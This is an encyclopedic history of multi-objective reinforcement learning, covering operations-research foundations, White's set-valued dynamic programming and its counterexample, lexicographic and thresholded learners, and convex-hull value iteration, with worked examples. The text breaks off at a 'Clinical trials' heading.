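# The early history of multi-objective reinforcement learning, up to the 2013 survey by Roijers and colleagues

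## Decisions with several rewards before reinforcement learning, 1964 to 1983

Multi-objective reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which agents pursue several goals at once. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent receives one number, a reward, after each action and learns to maximize the total. A multi-objective agent receives a list of numbers, one for each goal, such as speed or fuel use. Usually no way of acting is best for every goal, so it is unclear at the outset what the agent should learn to do. Learning algorithms for this problem date from the 1990s, but most of the concepts behind them are older and come from operations research, the mathematical study of planning and management decisions.

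### Markov decision processes

Both fields model step-by-step choice as a Markov decision process (MDP). *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2013) defines an MDP as having a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, and a transition function T(s, a, s′), which gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. It also has a reward function R(s, a, s′) for these transitions, a probability distribution over starting states, and a discount factor γ (0 ≤ γ < 1) that makes later rewards count for less.

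A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A stationary policy looks only at the current state, while a non-stationary one may also take account of the time or of what happened earlier. A deterministic policy never randomizes and a stochastic one may. The return is the discounted sum of the rewards, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on. (When the process stops after a fixed number of steps, people usually drop the discount and take the plain sum.) The value V(s) of a policy is its expected return from state s. For a deterministic stationary policy that picks action a in state s, the value obeys the Bellman equation:

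V(s) = Σ T(s, a, s′) [ R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) ], summed over next states s′

The value of a state is the reward for the next move plus the discounted value of the state it leads to. Taking the maximum of this sum over all actions gives the Bellman optimality equation, whose solution is the best attainable value. With a single reward, there is always a deterministic stationary policy that attains this value from every state.

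Planning means computing a good policy from known transition probabilities and rewards. Value iteration, for example, starts with V = 0 everywhere and repeatedly applies the right-hand side of the optimality equation until the values converge. Learning means finding a good policy by trial and error, without being given the model. The best-known learning method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate for each state-action pair. After each action, it moves the estimate for that pair towards the reward received plus the discounted best estimate at the next state.

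### Rewards as vectors

A multi-objective MDP is an ordinary MDP except that the reward at each step and the value of a policy are vectors with one number per objective. According to *Introduction to multiobjectiveMDP*, the guide to a recent software package for such problems, a survey for the journal *Interfaces* found that multiple objectives were one of the main obstacles to using MDPs in practice.

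Roijers and colleagues use mining as an example. As a hypothetical case, suppose policy A yields on average 8 kilos of copper and 2 of silver, policy B yields 3 and 6, and policy C yields 2 and 5. B is better than C on both metals, so nobody who wants copper and silver should choose C. A yields more copper than B but less silver, so the yields alone don't determine which of the two is better. One policy Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one. The undominated policies, here A and B, form the Pareto front.

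Choosing between A and B requires a preference between the objectives. A scalarization function expresses that preference by turning a value vector into one number. The simplest is linear scalarization, a weighted sum. If w is the weight on copper and 1 − w the weight on silver, A scores 8w + 2(1 − w) and B scores 3w + 6(1 − w), so A scores higher whenever w is above 4/9.

With a weighted sum, weighting the total reward gives the same result as weighting each reward vector and then adding up. Anyone who knows the weights in advance can therefore replace each reward vector with its weighted sum and solve the problem as an ordinary MDP.

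Nonlinear functions generally lack this property. Roijers and colleagues illustrate the point with the Tchebycheff function, which penalizes a vector for its largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point, plus a small multiple of the sum of its weighted shortfalls. Suppose the ideal point is (3, 3), the weights are each one half, the multiple is 0.01 and there is no discounting. An agent that collects (0, 3) and then (3, 0) has a total of (3, 3), which scores 0. Scored separately, the two rewards get −1.515 each, which sum to −3.03. Maximizing the sum of the separate scores is therefore a different problem from maximizing the score of the total. The Bellman equation does not help here, because how much the next reward changes the score depends on what the agent has already collected.

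### Dynamic programming without a single number

Dynamic programming, the method built on Bellman's equation, works backwards from the last decision. It rests on the principle of optimality: after the first decision of an optimal plan, the remaining decisions must be optimal from the state reached. In the 1960s several researchers asked what this principle requires. Mitten's *Composition Principles for Synthesis of Optimal Multistage Processes* (1964) gave conditions on how the returns of separate stages combine, under which optimal parts make up an optimal whole. Denardo's *Elements of sequential decision processes* (1966) relied on a monotonicity condition, that raising the return from future states must never lower the return now. When this condition holds, one policy is optimal for all states.

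Neither condition obviously requires returns to be single numbers. In *Dynamic Programming in Multiplicative Lattices*, a RAND Corporation memorandum with a 1965 journal version, Brown and Strauch (1964) extended the method to partially ordered criteria, under which some outcomes are neither better nor worse than others. They proved that optimal policies exist and that the principle of optimality holds when the outcomes form a certain kind of lattice. A lattice is an ordered set in which any two elements have a least upper bound. For example, vectors compared component by component form a lattice, in which the least upper bound of (8, 2) and (3, 6) is (8, 6).

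No mine in the example yields (8, 6), though, which makes such a theory hard to act on. Henig's *The Principle of Optimality in Dynamic Programming with Returns in Partially Ordered Sets* (1985) distinguished greatest returns, which are at least as good as every other return, from maximal returns, which no other return exceeds. Bellman's principle holds for maximal returns in Henig's model and leads to an algorithm for approximating them, but this takes significantly more work.

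Mitten's 1974 paper *Preference Order Dynamic Programming* replaces the numerical objective with a decision maker's preferences and gives conditions under which the backward recursion still finds an optimal sequence of decisions. Mitten imagined a computer presenting the alternatives at each stage and the decision maker picking the best before the procedure moves on. Sobel extended the theory to infinite horizons in 1975 and showed that an optimal policy exists if and only if some stationary policy is optimal.

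Studying shortest paths with several attributes, Henig (1994) argued that under common conditions the principle of optimality is valid if and only if a linear function of the attributes can represent the decision maker's preferences. This is the same obstacle as in the Tchebycheff example, expressed in terms of preferences.

### Unknown weights as a hidden state

If preferences are linear but the weights are not yet known, a planner needs a best policy for each possible set of weights. In 1980 C. C. White and Kim used existing theory to find these policies by translating the problem into a partially observable MDP (POMDP), a model in which the agent cannot see the full state and keeps a belief, meaning a probability for each state it might be in.

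Roijers and colleagues explain the translation by supposing that only one of the objectives is real and that the agent does not know which. Each state of the POMDP then combines a state of the original MDP, which the agent sees exactly, with the identity of the real objective, about which it never learns anything. Its belief about the real objective is a list of non-negative numbers that add up to one, just like a list of weights. The expected reward under a belief is the weighted sum of the rewards, so in the mining example a belief of 4/9 in copper and 5/9 in silver leaves the agent indifferent between A and B. A POMDP method that finds the best policy for every belief therefore finds the best policy for every weighting.

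For a finite number of steps, the two problems have exactly the same solutions. The translation is less attractive over an infinite horizon, where general POMDPs are undecidable, although a long finite horizon gives an approximation. A general POMDP method also does unnecessary work, because it is built to handle uncertain states and informative observations, while here the state is known and the observations reveal nothing about the objective. The method cannot handle nonlinear preferences, because a belief can only represent linear weights.

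### White's set-valued equations

Douglas J. White, a different White, aimed at the whole Pareto front. *Multi-objective infinite-horizon discounted Markov decision processes* (1982) keeps the backward recursion of dynamic programming but stores a set of vectors for each state where the ordinary method stores one number. For a process that ends at step N, with a final reward R(N, s) that depends on the last state, the equations are:

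U(N, s) = { R(N, s) }

U(t, s) = eff ⋃ₐ { R(s, a) + Σⱼ p(j | s, a) vⱼ : vⱼ ∈ U(t+1, j) }

Here p(j | s, a) is the probability of moving to state j, and "eff" means "delete every dominated vector". The computation runs like this:

1. At the last step, give each state a set holding only its final reward.
2. Go back one step. For a state s and an action a, choose one vector from the set of each state that a can lead to.
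3. Average the chosen vectors, using the transition probabilities as weights, and add the immediate reward.
4. Do this for every possible combination of choices and for every action, and pool the results.
5. Delete the dominated vectors. What remains is the set for s at this step. Repeat until the first step.

With one objective, each set contains only its largest number, and the procedure is ordinary dynamic programming. Discounting multiplies the averaged future vectors by γ.

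Step 4 requires a lot of computation. An action that can lead to three states with ten vectors each produces a thousand candidates. The front can also be very large. Mandow, Perez-de-la-Cruz and Pozas (2021), in *Multi-objective dynamic programming with limited precision*, show this with a chain of d decisions, each giving a reward of either (1, 0) or (0, 1). The chain has 2ᵈ policies. Without discounting they produce only d + 1 different values, but with γ = 1/2 every policy has a different value and none dominates another. If the choice repeats forever, the front is infinite. Mandow and colleagues knew of no practical application of White's algorithm to general problems, and proposed rounding the vectors at every step to keep the sets small.

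Over an infinite horizon, one policy can dominate another even though the two are incomparable over every finite horizon. The sets therefore approach the true front only with an extra test of dominance in the limit. White also used a policy that alternates between two actions to show that a non-stationary policy can dominate a stationary one even when no other stationary policy does.

Henig's *Vector-Valued Dynamic Programming* (1983) showed that, under monotonicity conditions that MDPs satisfy, at least one undominated policy is stationary, and every undominated return is a weighted average of the returns of stationary policies. This limits how much non-stationary policies can add.

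### What the equations compute

White stated as a theorem that the sets U(t, s) are exactly the undominated values of the policies in his model. These policies are Markov, meaning that their choices may depend only on the current state and the time. Researchers, including Mandow and colleagues, relied on the theorem for four decades, but it is false. Mifrani (2023) refuted it in *A Counterexample and a Corrective to the Vector Extension of the Bellman Equations*, with an example small enough to check by hand. The paper appeared in the *Annals of Operations Research* in 2025.

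The example has two states, two actions and three decisions, followed by a final reward of (1, 0) in s₁ or (0, 1) in s₂.

| State | Action | Reward | Chance that the next state is s₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| s₁ | a₁ | (11, −5) | 3/4 |
| s₁ | a₂ | (9, 5) | 1/2 |
| s₂ | a₁ | (5, 5) | 1/2 |
| s₂ | a₂ | (5, −10) | 1/2 |

There are four ways to assign actions to the two states at each of the three decisions, which gives 64 deterministic Markov policies. Mifrani evaluated all of them from s₁ and found six undominated value vectors. White's equations give thirteen vectors, including those six and seven that no Markov policy attains.

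One of the seven is (30.0, −7.8), which no Markov policy can earn. The equations produce it by taking a₁ first, then adding the vector (21.19, −7.19) for the case where the next state is s₁ and (12.5, 10.5) for the case where it is s₂. Each of these vectors is attainable on its own, but the first requires the agent to choose a₁ in s₁ at the third decision, and the second requires a₂ there. A Markov policy has only one instruction for s₁ at that decision, so to earn (30.0, −7.8) the agent would have to remember its state one step earlier.

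In the proof, White asserts without justification that a vector assembled from attainable pieces is attainable. This is true with a single reward, because one policy is optimal from every state and the pieces always fit together. With several rewards, the continuations chosen from different states may require conflicting actions later on.

Mifrani also proved that the equations compute the undominated values over a larger class of policies, whose choices may depend on the whole sequence of states so far. The example has 16,384 such policies, and a full search of them returned exactly the same thirteen vectors. White's algorithm therefore needs no change if the user is willing to run policies that remember past states. The original theorem still holds in two special cases. One is a process with at most two decisions, where the second comes right after the first move and there is nothing earlier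 to remember. The other is a process with deterministic transitions, where each action leads to only one state, so no two continuations can conflict. When Mifrani reran the example with deterministic transitions, the equations and a search of the 64 policies gave the same four vectors.

A user who insists on Markov policies needs another method. In *Linear programming for finite-horizon vector-valued Markov decision processes*, Mifrani and Noll (2025) describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each state at each step. These frequencies satisfy linear constraints, and the deterministic policies correspond to corners of the region those constraints define. An algorithm can list the undominated corners. They also compare each policy with stochastic ones, so their test is stricter than White's. In the counterexample, (27.6, 0.4) is one of the six undominated vectors, but tossing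 a coin between the policies worth (26.5, 5.5) and (28.7, −2.0) yields about (27.6, 1.8) on average. The public software package *multiobjectiveMDP* (Mifrani, 2026) now includes both methods.

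## The first learning algorithms, 1995 to 1998: competing goals and ranked criteria

White's equations and the related planning methods need the transition probabilities in advance. In the mid-1990s, researchers began building agents that pursue several goals while learning by trial and error.

### One learner per goal

*W-learning* (Humphrys, 1995) put several Q-learners inside one robot, each with its own goal, and had them compete for control. In each state, control goes to the learner that stands to lose the most if another one chooses the action. Jonas Karlsson's 1997 doctoral thesis also used a separate learning module for each goal.

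This kind of competition misses compromises. Suppose a cleaning robot has three options. Driving straight to its charger is worth 10 to the charging learner and 0 to the cleaning learner. Cleaning a distant room is worth 0 to the charging learner and 10 to the cleaning learner. Sweeping the floor on the way to the charger is worth 8 to each. Neither learner ranks sweeping on the way first, so the robot never does it.

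One solution is for each learner to report a value for every action and for the robot to take the action with the highest total, here 16. But an ordinary Q-learner estimates values as if it will make all later decisions itself, so its estimates are too high when it shares control. If each learner instead estimates values for the actions the robot actually takes (a method called Sarsa), the totals lead to the policy with the highest sum of rewards. This is linear scalarization again, with equal weights.

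### Leibniz's ass

In *Multi-Criteria Reinforcement Learning* (1998), Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári used a single learner and ranked its criteria by importance. Their example, which they call Leibniz's ass, is a hungry ass halfway between two plates of food. If it goes to one plate, someone may steal the food from the other. An ass that cannot accept any theft stays in the middle, guards both plates and starves.

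The problem can be written as an MDP with twelve states, since the ass can be at the left plate, at the right plate or in the middle, and each plate can be full or empty. The ass can stay, move left or move right. Staying at a full plate earns one unit of food and empties the plate, and staying at an empty one may bring new food. Food can be stolen only from a plate the ass has left unguarded, and never while the ass is in the middle.

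A sensible ass eats enough to survive and, subject to that, loses as little food as possible. Gábor and colleagues express this by counting food only up to the survival level. They then compare policies lexicographically, the way a dictionary orders words: counted food decides, and thefts matter only when the counted food is equal. Suppose survival takes 5 units:

| Policy | Food eaten | Food counted | Thefts |
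|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 9 | 5 | 4 |
| Moderate | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| Timid | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The moderate policy wins. Without the cap, the greedy policy would win, and thefts would matter only if two policies yielded exactly the same amount of food. Ranking policies directly goes back to the preference orders of Mitten and Sobel, but the cap gives the lower-ranked criterion some influence.

### When an optimal policy exists

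Gábor and colleagues proved a general theorem about vector returns under a fixed ordering. For a finite number of states and actions, its main conditions are:

- The ordering can compare any two returns, and every bounded set of returns has a least upper bound.
- If a rising sequence of returns converges, its limit is at least as good as its first member.
- The rule that computes an action's return from later returns is continuous and monotone, and it is a contraction, meaning that it brings any two sets of estimates closer together by at least a fixed factor.
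- Value iteration leads to the same unique values from every bounded starting point.

Under these conditions, value iteration finds the optimal values, and a stationary policy that takes the best action in each state according to those values is also optimal. Policy improvement also works, because switching to actions that look better under the current policy's values never makes the policy worse.

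With a single reward, the last condition follows from the contraction, because taking a maximum never increases the distance between two sets of estimates. This property fails for lexicographic order. Suppose two actions have returns (5, 0) and (5, 10), with both numbers to be maximized. The best return is (5, 10). If the estimate (5, 0) rises to (5.001, 0), it becomes the best, so a change of 0.001 in one estimate moves the second component of the maximum by 10.

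Gábor and colleagues therefore argued for convergence one component at a time. This requires each component of an action's return to depend only on the same component of later returns. The main criterion is then an ordinary single-reward problem, and its values converge. Since there are finitely many actions, they argued, the set of actions best on the main criterion eventually stops changing. From then on, the next criterion is also an ordinary problem with fewer actions to choose from, so its values converge too. The same argument applies to each remaining criterion in order.

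This argument does not cover actions that tie only in the limit. With γ = 1/2, receiving one unit per step forever and receiving a single immediate payment of two units are both worth 2. Value iteration starting from zero estimates the stream's value as 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, always below 2. Because the estimates never tie, the lower-ranked criterion is never used, even if the stream is far better on it. An optimal policy still exists, and solving the criteria strictly one after another would find it. A cap below 2 also helps in this example, because both estimates reach it after a few steps and tie exactly.

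### Learning, and a test on tic-tac-toe

For two criteria, the learning rule leaves the Q-learning update for the main criterion unchanged. The update for the second is:

Q₂(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q₂(s, a) + α [ R₂ + γ max Q₂(s′, b) ]

The learning rate α sets how far each experience moves the estimate. The maximum is taken only over actions b that have the highest Q₁ in the next state s′. If the rows of the table above were three actions available in s′, the update would use the moderate action's two thefts. A maximum over all actions would use the timid action's zero thefts, although the agent would never choose that action.

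For the experiment, Gábor and colleagues used a different algorithm, adaptive real-time dynamic programming (ARTDP), which builds a model of the game during play and plans with it. They did so because tic-tac-toe has an opponent and they treated it as a worst-case problem. The existing version of Q-learning for such problems only lowers its estimates. With ranked criteria, an estimate for the second criterion can fall too low while the first is still settling, and it then never recovers.

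The main criterion was the result (+1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss) and the second was to finish quickly. The learner always moved first and always took the action that currently looked best. Its five opponents ranged from perfect play (randomness 0) to fully random play (randomness 1). After training, an exhaustive search of the positions the learner could reach gave the share of final positions in which it had not lost:

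| Opponent's randomness | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-criterion ARTDP | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Multi-criteria ARTDP | 0.85 | 1 | 0.96 | 1 | 1 |

Against the four imperfect opponents, the multi-criteria learner also finished in about 3.3 steps on average, compared with about 4.2.

Surprisingly, the learner that preferred short games lost less often, which the paper attributes to exploration. The step counts started at zero, so untried moves looked quick and the multi-criteria learner tried more of them. The single-criterion learner achieved comparable results when given either of two standard exploration methods. The gap in the table is therefore mostly evidence about exploration, and little evidence about the benefit of ranking criteria. The experiment also did not test the Q-learning rule or a capped criterion, the parts of the work that later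 researchers took up.

### Problems with the cap

Capped food does not add up step by step, so the ass's problem does not quite fit the theory. Gábor and colleagues replaced the true capped value with an approximation. For non-negative rewards and a cap c, it amounts to:

v(s) = min( c, R(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) v(s′) ), summed over next states s′

The approximation never overestimates, so a policy that reaches the cap by this measure does provide enough food. But it can reject policies that are good enough. Suppose the ass needs 5 units, and an action leads with equal chance to a state worth 10 units or to one worth nothing. Ignoring discounting, the action yields 5 units on average. The approximation caps the 10 at 5 before averaging, which gives 2.5.

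In 2004 the authors revised the paper and thanked Peter Geibel for finding a flaw in how the original version turned the constrained problem into an unconstrained one. In the revision, they acknowledged that the approximation may lose optimal solutions.

The general scheme is now called thresholded lexicographic ordering. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Tercan and Prabhu, 2024) defines it for any number of objectives. The user ranks the objectives and sets a threshold for each except the last, and values above a threshold count as equal to it. The paper notes that the Q-learning version has no convergence guarantee, because the Bellman optimality equation does not hold for such preferences.

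Issabekov and Vamplew (2012), in *An Empirical Comparison of Two Common Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, compared the two most widely used methods on benchmark problems and identified features of the problems that affected each method's performance. One feature that matters for thresholds is when the rewards arrive. An ass that needs 5 units and has already eaten 4 needs only one more, but a learner that looks only at the current state still aims for 5. The agent therefore has to keep track of the rewards so far and, with discounting, the time as well, unless all rewards come at the end. *Issues with Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Watkins and colleagues, 2024) credits this exception to the 2012 paper.

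Geibel had already tried this remedy. Geibel (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning for MDPs with Constraints*, compared four ways to maximize one reward while keeping another within a limit, using 20 randomly generated MDPs with 2 to 50 states:

- Linear programming, which needs a known model and may return a stochastic policy, gave the best results.
- Learning with a weighted sum of the two rewards, and adjusting the weight until the policy met the limit, did almost as well. The linear programs rarely made use of randomization, which explains the small difference.
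- The 1998 recursion, with its cap tuned by trial and error, was acceptable but less stable.
- Adding the accumulated cost to the state did worst, because it made the state space much larger and required rounding the costs.

The comparison was somewhat unfair to the 1998 method, which is meant for problems that require a minimum gain, such as a minimum amount of food. Geibel tested it on problems that set a maximum cost, after adding a constant to make the costs non-negative, and left open how well it performs on the problems it was meant for.

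Tercan and Prabhu found another failure, which occurs even when the reward comes only at the end. In their maze, the agent's main objective is to reach a goal, and its second is to avoid bad tiles. With discounting, only the final move into the goal can reach the full threshold. Everywhere else the main objective looks unmet, so the agent heads for the goal and ignores the bad tiles. Without discounting, every move leaves the goal within reach and meets the threshold, so the agent never has to go there. They argue that earlier tests missed this because the second objective was to save time, which pushes the agent to finish anyway. Li and Czarnecki (2018), in *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning*, had replaced fixed thresholds with a tolerance that accepts any action whose value is close enough to the best. According to Tercan and Prabhu, this method has a similar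 problem in the maze.

Their own alternative adjusts the policy directly. It improves the most important objective still below its threshold, while steering away from changes that would harm the objectives ranked above it. In this kind of maze, 4 of 10 training runs produced policies that succeeded in 90% of episodes. In a maze with main rewards along the way, 7 of 10 did. The method is far from reliable, but it does better than the thresholded Q-learner, which fails in both mazes.

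### Space Traders

Chance causes a further problem that remembering past rewards does not solve. In *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley (2020) show this problem with a game called Space Traders. A ship flies from planet A to planet B and back, choosing one of three routes each way. The aim is to minimize the average time while keeping at least an 88% chance of completing the round trip.

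| Route | A to B: success, average time | B to A: success, average time |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect | 100%, 12 | 100%, 10 |
| Direct | 90%, 5.5 | 90%, 7.9 |
| Teleport | 85%, 0 | 85%, 0 |

The best deterministic policy is to fly direct on the way out and indirect on the way back. It succeeds 90% of the time and takes 14.5 time units on average (5.5 for the outward flight plus 0.9 × 10 for the return, since one ship in ten never starts back).

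A thresholded Q-learner does not find the best policy. At B, both the direct and the indirect route meet the 88% threshold, so the agent picks the direct one, which is faster. The agent must then take the indirect route from A, because flying direct would lower the overall success rate to 81% and teleporting would lower it to 76.5%. The resulting policy also succeeds 90% of the time but takes 19.9, so the best policy dominates it. The right choice at B depends on the chance that a ship fails to reach B. Remembering past rewards does not help the agent account for this, because every ship that reaches B has a success reward of zero so far.

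Ding, Vamplew and colleagues (2025), in *An empirical investigation of value-based multi-objective reinforcement learning for stochastic environments*, tested how often this happens in practice. In 20 runs of 20,000 episodes each, the standard method found the best policy once. It ended with the dominated policy 13 times, and twice with a policy that misses the 88% target. When they reduced the learning rate gradually to zero, which steadies the estimates, all 20 runs settled on the dominated policy. They then tried three repairs, again with a falling learning rate:

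| Method | Runs finding the best policy, original game | Runs finding it in variants |
|---|---|---|
| Standard method | 20 runs, 0 successes | not applicable |
| Penalty of −1 for a lost ship | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 with a third state |
| Statistics on all episodes | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 with different travel times |
| Choosing a whole policy at the start | 20 of 20 | 19 of 20 and 20 of 20 |

The penalty works because it makes the average reward on arrival at B reflect the risk of the outward flight. Adding a state that delays the loss of the ship removes that information. The method that uses statistics estimates how each choice affects the average over all episodes, including those that never reach the current state, but exploratory moves distort these estimates.

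Choosing a whole policy in advance avoids the problem, but the number of policies grows too fast for this to be practical. With three actions per state, two states give 9 policies and ten states give 59,049. The method is also sensitive to noise. Ding and colleagues found that with a constant learning rate, it succeeded in only 14, 13 and 10 of 20 runs on the three versions of the game. Because the threshold is hard, small errors can change which policy ranks first. A few lucky flights can lift the estimate for a policy with an 81% success rate above 88%, and the agent then briefly ranks it as the best.

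An agent can also choose between policies at random. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley calculate that if it teleports out and returns by the indirect route on 65% of its trips, and flies indirect both ways on the rest, it succeeds 90.25% of the time with an average time of 13.2. Both figures are better than those of the best deterministic policy. Ordinary Q-learning can find both policies in the mixture, because each is optimal for some linear weighting. However, users who need consistent behaviour may not want an agent that switches between them.

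## From one policy to all of them: 2001 to 2012

Ranked criteria and thresholds require someone to set priorities before the agent starts learning. In the 2000s, researchers turned to cases where priorities change over time or nobody can state them in advance.

In *The Steering Approach for Multi-Criteria Reinforcement Learning* (2001), Mannor and Shimkin required only that the agent's long-run average reward end up in a target region. Suppose a greenhouse needs an average temperature between 20 and 22 degrees. Its cooler brings the air to between 10 and 15 degrees, and its heater to between 25 and 30. Neither can hold the air in the target range, but a controller can keep the average there by cooling whenever the average so far is above 22 and heating whenever it is below 20. With several rewards, the agent steers its average towards the nearest point of the target region. Progress in each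 direction is a single number, so an ordinary learner can handle it. In *A Geometric Approach to Multi-Criterion Reinforcement Learning* (2004), they showed that a finite number of directions is enough for any desired precision. Their guarantee builds on Blackwell's 1956 theory of games with vector payoffs. It holds even if an adversary interferes with the rewards and transitions, as long as the process keeps returning to some reference state.

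Natarajan and Tadepalli's *Dynamic Preferences in Multi-Criteria Reinforcement Learning* (2005) kept weighted sums but let the weights change. Their agent stores the policies it has learned and their value vectors. When new weights arrive, it picks the stored policy with the highest weighted score and continues learning from there. In the mining example, a weight of 0.3 on copper gives policy A a score of 3.8 and policy B a score of 5.1, so the agent would start from B. In tests on network routing and a version of the hungry-ass problem, a small number of policies covered the infinitely many possible weights well. The method keeps its values in a table, which limits it to small problems. *Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Abels, Roijers and colleagues, 2019) later introduced a deep-learning method for handling changing weights.

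### A maze with four stashes of food

Barrett and Narayanan (2008), in *Learning All Optimal Policies with Multiple Criteria*, set out to find every policy that is best for some set of weights. They illustrate the problem with guinea pigs in a maze that has four stashes of hay and carrot. A guinea pig can eat only one stash per run. Chester likes only hay, Milo likes only carrot, and Louis likes both equally. If w is the weight on hay and 1 − w the weight on carrot, the stashes score as follows:

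| Location | Hay, carrot | Score | Best when |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | w | w is above 0.6 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 1 − w | w is below 0.4 |
| 3 | (0.6, 0.6) | 0.6 | w is between 0.4 and 0.6 |
| 4 | (0.7, 0.4) | 0.4 + 0.3w | never |

Location 4 beats location 3 only if w is above 2/3, and it beats location 1 only if w is below 4/7. No weight meets both conditions, yet no single location Pareto-dominates location 4, because it has more carrot than location 1 and more hay than locations 2 and 3.

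A guinea pig that went to location 1 on 30% of its runs and to location 3 on the rest would average (0.72, 0.42), which is more of both foods than location 4 gives. The weighted score of this average is the average of the two locations' scores, in the same proportions, so at least one of the two locations must score higher than location 4 whatever the weights.

Plotting the stashes as points, with hay on one axis and carrot on the other, shows the same fact geometrically. The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest convex shape that contains them all. Here it is a triangle with corners at locations 1, 2 and 3, and location 4 lies inside it. Each corner is the farthest point in some direction, and each direction corresponds to a set of weights. In this literature, "convex hull" usually means just the corners that are best for some non-negative weights, or the policies that produce them.

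### Value iteration with hulls

In most MDPs there are far too many policies to evaluate one by one. Barrett and Narayanan therefore find the hull by value iteration, with a set of vectors in place of each number:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) hull ⋃ Q(s′, a′), summed over next states s′, with the union over actions a′

Here R(s, a) is the expected reward vector. One update works like this:

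1. For each possible next state, pool the sets of all its actions and keep only the corners of their hull.
2. Multiply each vector by γ and by the probability of reaching that state.
3. Add the sets of the different next states, by forming every sum that takes one vector from each set. Again keep only the corners.
4. Add the reward vector to every vector that remains.

The algorithm repeats this for all states and actions until the sets converge. The procedure closely resembles White's equations, but White removes only dominated vectors, while Barrett and Narayanan remove every vector that is not a corner.

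The stricter rule also avoids the conflict that undermined White's theorem. Suppose a door leads with equal chance to room X, which offers hay (1, 0) or carrot (0, 1), or to room Y, which offers hay (1, 0) or a mixed stash (0.6, 0.6). Without discounting, there are four possible plans:

| Choice in X | Choice in Y | Average | Best when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hay | Hay | (1, 0) | w is above 0.6 |
| Hay | Mixed | (0.8, 0.3) | w is between 0.5 and 0.6 |
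| Carrot | Mixed | (0.3, 0.8) | w is below 0.5 |
| Carrot | Hay | (0.5, 0.5) | never |

None of these averages dominates another, so White's equations keep all four. But carrot is best in X only if w is below 0.5, and hay is best in Y only if w is above 0.6. No w meets both conditions, so the hull for non-negative weights leaves out the inconsistent plan, which makes both choices. Each remaining vector comes from choices that are all best for the same weights, so a single policy can achieve it without remembering past states.

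### Proof and cost

To prove the method correct, Barrett and Narayanan fix the weights w and follow the highest weighted score in each set, Q_w(s, a), through one update:

- The same reward vector goes into every sum, so it simply adds its own weighted score, w · R(s, a).
- Multiplying a set by γ or by a probability multiplies its highest score by the same number.
- The algorithm combines the vectors of different next states in every possible way, so the highest total is the sum of the highest scores.
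- Taking the hull never removes the highest score. The highest score in a pooled set is therefore the maximum over the actions.

Together, these steps give:

Q_w(s, a) = w · R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) max Q_w(s′, a′), summed over next states s′, with the maximum over actions a′

This is ordinary value iteration with the single reward w · R. After any number of updates, the sets contain the values that ordinary value iteration would have reached for each choice of weights, so the method needs no more iterations than the ordinary one.

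Each iteration takes much longer, though. If each hull has n corners and there are d objectives, adding two hulls can multiply the work by about n to the power 2⌊d/2⌋, where ⌊d/2⌋ is d/2 rounded down. With ten corners per hull, the factor is 10,000 for four objectives and a million for six. Faster methods exist for two or three objectives. The number of corners can also be very large, because in the worst case every deterministic policy is best for some weights. With four actions and ten states, there are over a million deterministic policies.

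Barrett and Narayanan thought the extra work was manageable for up to about five objectives, and few problems at the time had more. They also suggested ways to reduce it. If all weights are positive, for example, the algorithm needs only part of each hull. It could also record why it kept or deleted each vector, and rebuild a hull only when one of those reasons no longer held.

### The resource-gathering test

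Barrett and Narayanan tried the method on a small grid game. An agent leaves its home base, picks up one or both of two resources, and earns a reward of 1 for each one it brings back. Two squares contain enemies, and each time the agent steps on either square, it has a 10% chance of being attacked. An attack gives it a reward of -1, sends it home and destroys its cargo. The game has three separate objectives, one for avoiding attacks and one for each resource. The discount factor is 0.9.

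Six policies were best for some non-negative weights:

| Resources collected | Route |
|---|---|
| 2 only | Avoids both enemies |
| 1 only | Avoids both enemies |
| 1 only | Passes enemy 1 once |
| 1 only | Passes enemy 1 in both directions |
| Both | Avoids enemy 1, passes enemy 2 |
| Both | Passes both enemies |

Three of the six collect only resource 1, by routes that differ in risk. A riskier route can be better if it is shorter, because two extra steps reduce the value of a reward by 19% at this discount. Collecting both resources while avoiding both enemies is not optimal for any weights. The test was a demonstration, without running times or comparisons with other methods.

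An observer can also use the hull to infer an agent's preferences. If a guinea pig with linear preferences chooses optimally and goes to location 3, its weight on hay must be between 0.4 and 0.6. Barrett and Narayanan proposed combining such ranges from many observed choices to narrow down an agent's weights.

### From planning to learning

The 2008 paper describes a planning method, although Barrett and Narayanan use "learning" in its title for what value iteration computes. The update requires the transition probabilities, and no agent gathers experience. They noted that the same idea would work with trial-and-error methods that are off-policy, meaning they can learn about one policy while following another. The methods must be off-policy because the agent learns about many policies at once but can follow only one at a time.

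They knew of no earlier method that found the best policies for all linear weights, but White and Kim had published one for planning in 1980, and a learning version had appeared in Japan. *荷重報酬和モデルで表されるタスク族に対する一括強化学習法* (roughly, "Parallel reinforcement learning for task families defined by weighted sums of rewards"; Hiraoka and Mishima, 2006) runs Q-learning for all weights at once. Each update moves a set of vectors, rather than a single number, part of the way towards a new estimate. It does this by scaling and adding sets, much as in the steps above.

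In Q-learning, a set can grow with every experience, because each update keeps part of the old set and adds the new one, whereas value iteration replaces the old set. With two objectives, adding a hull with n corners to one with m corners can produce a hull with n + m corners. Hiraoka, Yoshida and Mishima (2007), in *Parallel Reinforcement Learning for Weighted Multi-criteria Model with Adaptive Margin*, addressed this growth with adaptive margins, tolerances that allow simpler, approximate sets. A journal version followed in 2009.

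### Clinical trials

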